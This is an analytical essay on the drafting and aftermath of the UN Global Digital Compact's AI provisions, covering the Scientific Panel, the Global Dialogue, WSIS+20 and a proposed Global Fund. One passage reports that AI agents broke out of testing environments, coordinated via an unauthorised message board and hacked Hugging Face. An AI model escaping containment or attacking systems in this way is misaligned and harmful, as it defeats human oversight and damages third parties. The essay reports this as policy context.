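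Paragraph 63 of the adopted text refers to "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. These are to take into account a recommendation for a global AI fund from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General had convened. The idea of a fund therefore survived only as the Advisory Body's proposal. Developing countries did keep a provision from Rev.2 that encourages partnerships to widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power, although "encourage" was one of the verbs Teleanu had doubted in May.

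### Small changes of wording

Some of the most significant edits to the AI objective changed only a word or two. Digital Watch's post on Rev.2 highlights the change from "scientific consensus" to "scientific understanding". Promoting consensus requires scientists from different countries to agree on joint findings, which governments then find awkward to ignore, whereas a report that sets out several competing views can promote understanding. The change also removed the wording that supported Teleanu's description of the Panel, which she had given less than a month earlier.

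The commitment to common rules weakened in stages. The zero draft favoured "harmonization" of norms, safety standards and risk management, or making them more alike. Rev.1 and Rev.2 called for "interoperable" norms and standards, which can differ but must work together. Under Rev.3, states would support compatible approaches by "sharing best practices", and the paragraph no longer mentioned safety standards or risk management. Teleanu recorded the removal of "harmonization" from a separate appeal to standards organisations, but the later steps are visible only in the texts themselves.

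The adjective for the UN's role in AI governance changed with every draft up to Rev.3, from "central" in the zero draft to "vital" in Rev.1, "critical" in Rev.2 and "important" in Rev.3. "Vital" and "critical" mean almost the same thing, but "central" puts the UN in the middle of AI governance, while "important" makes it one of several bodies that matter. The verbs, however, gave the UN a larger role. It would only be "supporting" governance in the zero draft, but "shaping, enabling and supporting" it in Rev.3, so a government that wanted a strong UN role might reasonably have preferred the later version. Digital Watch noted the switch to "critical" but not the change in verbs.

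The commitment to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of non-binding standards that its member states adopted in 2021, weakened more clearly. The zero draft had states "commit to adhere" to it. Rev.1 listed it among "voluntary instruments" that they would respect, and from Rev.2 on they would only take it "into account". Neither Teleanu's list of key changes nor Digital Watch's posts mention this change. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024), dated 15 July, proposed restoring the commitment to adhere, but the reason it gave concerned another part of the same amendment, about recognising the work of industry, academia and civil society. The adopted text kept Rev.3's wording on both UNESCO and the UN's role.

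The limit to non-military uses had the widest effect. The zero draft restricted the Dialogue's work on standards to "non-military AI safety", although Digital Watch lists references to the "non-military domain" among the new elements of Rev.2. Rev.1 dropped the restriction, and Rev.2 applied it to a paragraph on trustworthy AI and several on cybersecurity. In Rev.3, the co-facilitators moved the restriction to paragraph 4, where it covers every objective, principle and commitment in the Compact.

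On the ICANN mailing list where Alexander had shared Rev.4, Kiki Fong Lim asked whether the "military domain" included intelligence work, national security in general, or the use of soldiers against civilians during unrest. Anna Karakhanyan raised the same problem with a version dated 6 September. Their questions are reasonable, because the drafts do not define the term. A government could avoid the Compact's promises on, for example, human oversight of AI by describing a system as military. The exclusion does not authorise anything, though, since international law applies to armed forces with or without the Compact. Surasky was also concerned that Rev.3 had removed Rev.2's reference to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. By July 2025, negotiators were repeating the limit in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*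 (2025), a draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue.

Some edits weakened the text, but Rev.2 added a commitment to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. Digital Watch recorded this addition, and member states adopted it.

### What states disagreed about

Teleanu quotes the drafters' explanation for the changes to the IGF passage, but her AI slides include no such explanation, and the best evidence of states' motives comes from outside observers. Surasky reports that the objections to Rev.3 in July reopened paragraphs 49 to 56, which include the provisions on the Panel and the Dialogue. He describes a clash between the United States and China over the development of AI and other new technologies. He says the European Union was more willing than either country to impose restrictions, while developing countries wanted governments to treat AI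 as a global good. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation adds that states clashed over the military use of technology.

These differences help explain the vaguer wording. Governments that disagree about whether to restrict AI can still agree to hold a dialogue about it, particularly if the text does not specify what the dialogue should achieve. But Surasky does not connect any government with a particular edit, and his list of reopened paragraphs omits paragraph 62, on financing, which also changed before adoption. Bargaining also continued after Rev.4. According to DENIC, some states broke the silence on that draft before the deadline of 29 August, little more than three weeks before the Summit.

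## Were the questions she raised answered after adoption?

Teleanu's book came out seven weeks after the Summit. Only its preface is available to show how the book judged the adopted text, and the opinions in it are the preface writer's. In the version Diplo reproduces, the writer observes that the number of concrete targets fell as the drafts advanced, and that negotiators often went back to agreed language when an issue was controversial. The drafts support the point about targets. By Rev.2, the co-facilitators had removed both the 10 Mb/s speed goal and the $100 million figure for the AI fund. The writer still calls adoption "a significant achievement" at a time of deep division between governments.

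Wainaina and Marani, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, were more enthusiastic. Shortly before the Summit, they described the final text's commitments as "concrete, measurable, and actionable", citing universal connectivity by 2030 and the connection of all schools. This is compatible with the preface, because the text could have lost some targets and kept others. But their examples also include a goal of developing innovative ways to finance access for the 2.6 billion people still offline, for which they mention no sum or deadline. Teleanu had questioned what promises of this kind in Rev.1 would mean in practice.

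*Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) gathers responses from seven experts. Alison Gillwald, who directs Research ICT Africa, saw a "significant erosion" of principles of equity and redress, and of commitments to international funding beyond AI. Like the preface writer, she thought it an achievement that governments had agreed at all. Her main objection is that the real divide is between people with the skills and money to profit from the internet and people who can barely use it. If she is right, a government could meet every connectivity target while inequality grew. Teleanu had raised a related point in May 2024, when she asked for more attention to the needs that developing countries had named themselves.

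Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, objected mainly to the process. In *a brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, Komaitis (2024) recalls that organisers cut outsiders off after two minutes, and that the co-facilitators once ended a consultation while people were still waiting to speak. In his response to Hendrix, he called the text "weak and vague" and complained that no one knew what the new bodies would do. Teleanu had asked the same thing about the Panel. But Komaitis saw "a whole new set of processes and organs", whereas she had found "not much new" in the proposals in Rev.1. He also thought that states had started almost from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with the preface writer's remark about agreed language, unless the old wording was added late to settle disputes. Komaitis had never liked the project, because he thought the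 UN should have waited for the WSIS review.

Teleanu also asked what the draft's appeals to companies required of them. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses companies, counted ten such appeals in the adopted text. He told Hendrix that some were fairly precise, but that the call for the industry to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks" sounded like self-regulation. He also noted that the Compact sets out no clear consequences for companies that behave badly.

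### What the Panel does, and who receives its reports

In May 2024 Teleanu asked what the Panel was expected to do and what would happen to its outputs. States answered in General Assembly resolution 79/325, which they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations record.

Under the United Nations resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, publish one summary report a year, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes when they think it necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe the evidence on a policy but cannot instruct governments to adopt it.

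The Secretary-General invites applications against published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. An earlier draft proposed an independent committee to help oversee the selection. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticised states for dropping the committee in the second revision, and the adopted resolution did not restore it. Governments can nominate candidates and have the final say on the list, but the Secretary-General draws it up.

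The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The reports now have named recipients, which they lacked in Rev.1, but it is less clear what the recipients must do. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, governments are to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, to inform that year's review of the Compact. These consultations are to take account of the Dialogue summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, but the resolution does not list the Panel's report among their inputs. The report's findings may therefore have little influence there unless the summaries repeat them.

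### Comparing drafts again in 2025

Digital Watch kept comparing drafts during these negotiations. CADE lists Digital Watch's updates on every version from the zero draft of March 2025 to the fourth revision in July. The update on the third revision, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), has no byline, so it shows that Diplo still used the method but not that Teleanu was still applying it.

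That post highlighted a plan for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review. CADE tracked the plan through the later texts and found that the fourth revision replaced the resolution with a negotiated "declaration", while in the adopted text governments only seek "common understandings". A resolution would have been a formal decision of the Assembly, but common understandings may be recorded only as a paragraph in a summary. Teleanu had tracked the same kind of softening in the Compact.

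The post is less reliable on military AI. It presents the exclusion of military uses as an addition in the third revision, which dates the dispute too late. The United Nations text of the second revision had already described the Compact's commitments as belonging to the "non-military domain". A week before the third revision, Global Partners Digital complained that this wording could leave many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, outside the Compact's scope. In the United Nations text of the third revision, the drafters applied the limit to the resolution itself.

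### What the Panel and the Dialogue have done

Governments launched the Dialogue politically in September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week, according to Fudan University. The Panel, whose co-chairs include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to IPS (2026). In the report, which covers seven areas, the Panel warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do.

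The first full Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics, civil society and the technical community among the participants. This answers Teleanu's question about the Contact Group in Rev.1, "What really changed?", because the people that draft had left out took part. However, the consultations that follow in 2027 will be between governments, so outsiders have regained a place only in the Dialogue.

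Accounts of the Dialogue differ on what Guterres asked for. Xinhua and IISD both list safety, capacity and transparency among his four priorities, but the fourth is human rights in Xinhua's account and "red lines" in IISD's, meaning things nobody should build or do with AI. Red lines would be the more demanding request, since the Compact already contains a good deal of language on human rights.

The Panel has also used its power to issue briefs between reports. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel published one in September 2026 about AI agents built by OpenAI. In July the agents had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief came out within about two months of the incident, which is much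 faster than an annual report but is not the early warning that the zero draft had asked of the Panel. A second brief, on building AI capacity, came out on 22 November.

Governments still disagree about what such findings are for. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the United States keeps this position, the consultations on common understandings will be difficult.

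The Indian delegate's question from May 2024 about where the Panel would be housed has been partly answered. The resolution places it "within the United Nations" and leaves the Secretary-General to find staff support from existing resources. The Dialogue has a joint secretariat of four bodies instead of the single body he wanted, according to United Nations (2026). They are the Secretary-General's executive office, ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the UN's digital work. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, expects the Panel's next annual report to inform it.

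### Overlap with WSIS, and who carries out the Compact

Teleanu had thought the fear of duplication was partly justified. Months after adoption, the South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, still found "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fitted with existing UN work. Komaitis had framed the choice as either WSIS taking over the follow-up to the Compact or the Compact absorbing WSIS.

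The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the WSIS+20 review on 17 December 2025, keeps both the Compact and the WSIS process and asks officials to connect them. The UN Group on the Information Society, a coordinating group of UN agencies, had already matched the Compact's commitments to WSIS structures. Governments asked it to write a joint implementation road map for the CSTD, the UN commission on science and technology, to consider in 2026. The agencies responsible for the WSIS action lines must also produce their own road maps by 2027, with "potential targets, indicators and metrics". Numerical targets that governments removed from the Compact could therefore return through the agencies, though no government is obliged to accept them. CADE's unsigned *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* calls these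 provisions "important pathways" and says the key will be how they are implemented.

The outcome is firmer on two points. Governments made the IGF a permanent UN forum, which ended the uncertainty that had made Rev.1's drafters so cautious about it. They also noted that the CSTD had set up a working group on data governance. Geneva diplomats had wanted to know how a data process in New York would relate to the CSTD, and the dialogue has now gone to the CSTD itself.

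The separate reviews that worried Teleanu remain. The Compact will be reviewed in 2027, the 2030 Agenda in 2030 and WSIS next in 2035, so a small mission will not face all three at once. But it also has the Dialogue, the IGF and the WSIS Forum every year, and a WSIS progress report every two years, so the total workload that the Indian delegate complained about has grown.

She had also found the Compact's paragraph on training officials too narrow. The UN General Assembly text goes further, calling for an AI fellowship for government officials and more policy expertise on the problems of governing technology. CADE reports that some states feared this would duplicate existing work. Governments were less helpful on her question about the meaning of "digital public infrastructure", recognising only that there are "multiple models and definitions". The outcome document does not mention the human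 rights advisory service. States note the human rights office's "ongoing efforts" to give advice, which is no more than Rev.2 offered.

### What became of the Global Fund

In July 2025 the Secretary-General delivered the financing options that the adopted text had requested. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the $100 million in Rev.1.

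The proposal sorts countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest tier have little computing power, few experts, scarce data and usually no national AI strategy, and private investors see no return in them. The fund would concentrate on these countries, with the goal of moving a group of them up one tier in two to four years. Guterres argued that other money would not reach them all. An AI summit in Africa had announced a $60 billion fund, for example, but many such announcements came with no clear source of money. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including small islands like those whose needs Teleanu had compared with Rev.1.

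Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms could also voluntarily contribute 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower rate. The report compares the idea to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The comparison is generous, because the platforms could stop contributing at any time.

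At the WSIS Forum, Teleanu wanted governments to say how they saw the work being done, and by which agencies. The UN's online tracker now provides some of this information. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* names the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as the lead on AI financing and gives a deadline of 25 September 2025. It also marks the milestone "Completed" because the Secretary-General had submitted his report, so by that measure the Compact's promise on AI financing has been kept even if no one ever pays into a fund.

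Guterres has kept asking for money for the fund. "Our target is $3 billion," he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN India. At the launch of the Panel's report in July, he promised to set out proposals "soon" for helping countries build capacity (United Nations, 2026). At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, he pointed to 27 centres of excellence in a UN-supported capacity-building network, but EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* still described the fund as a proposal.
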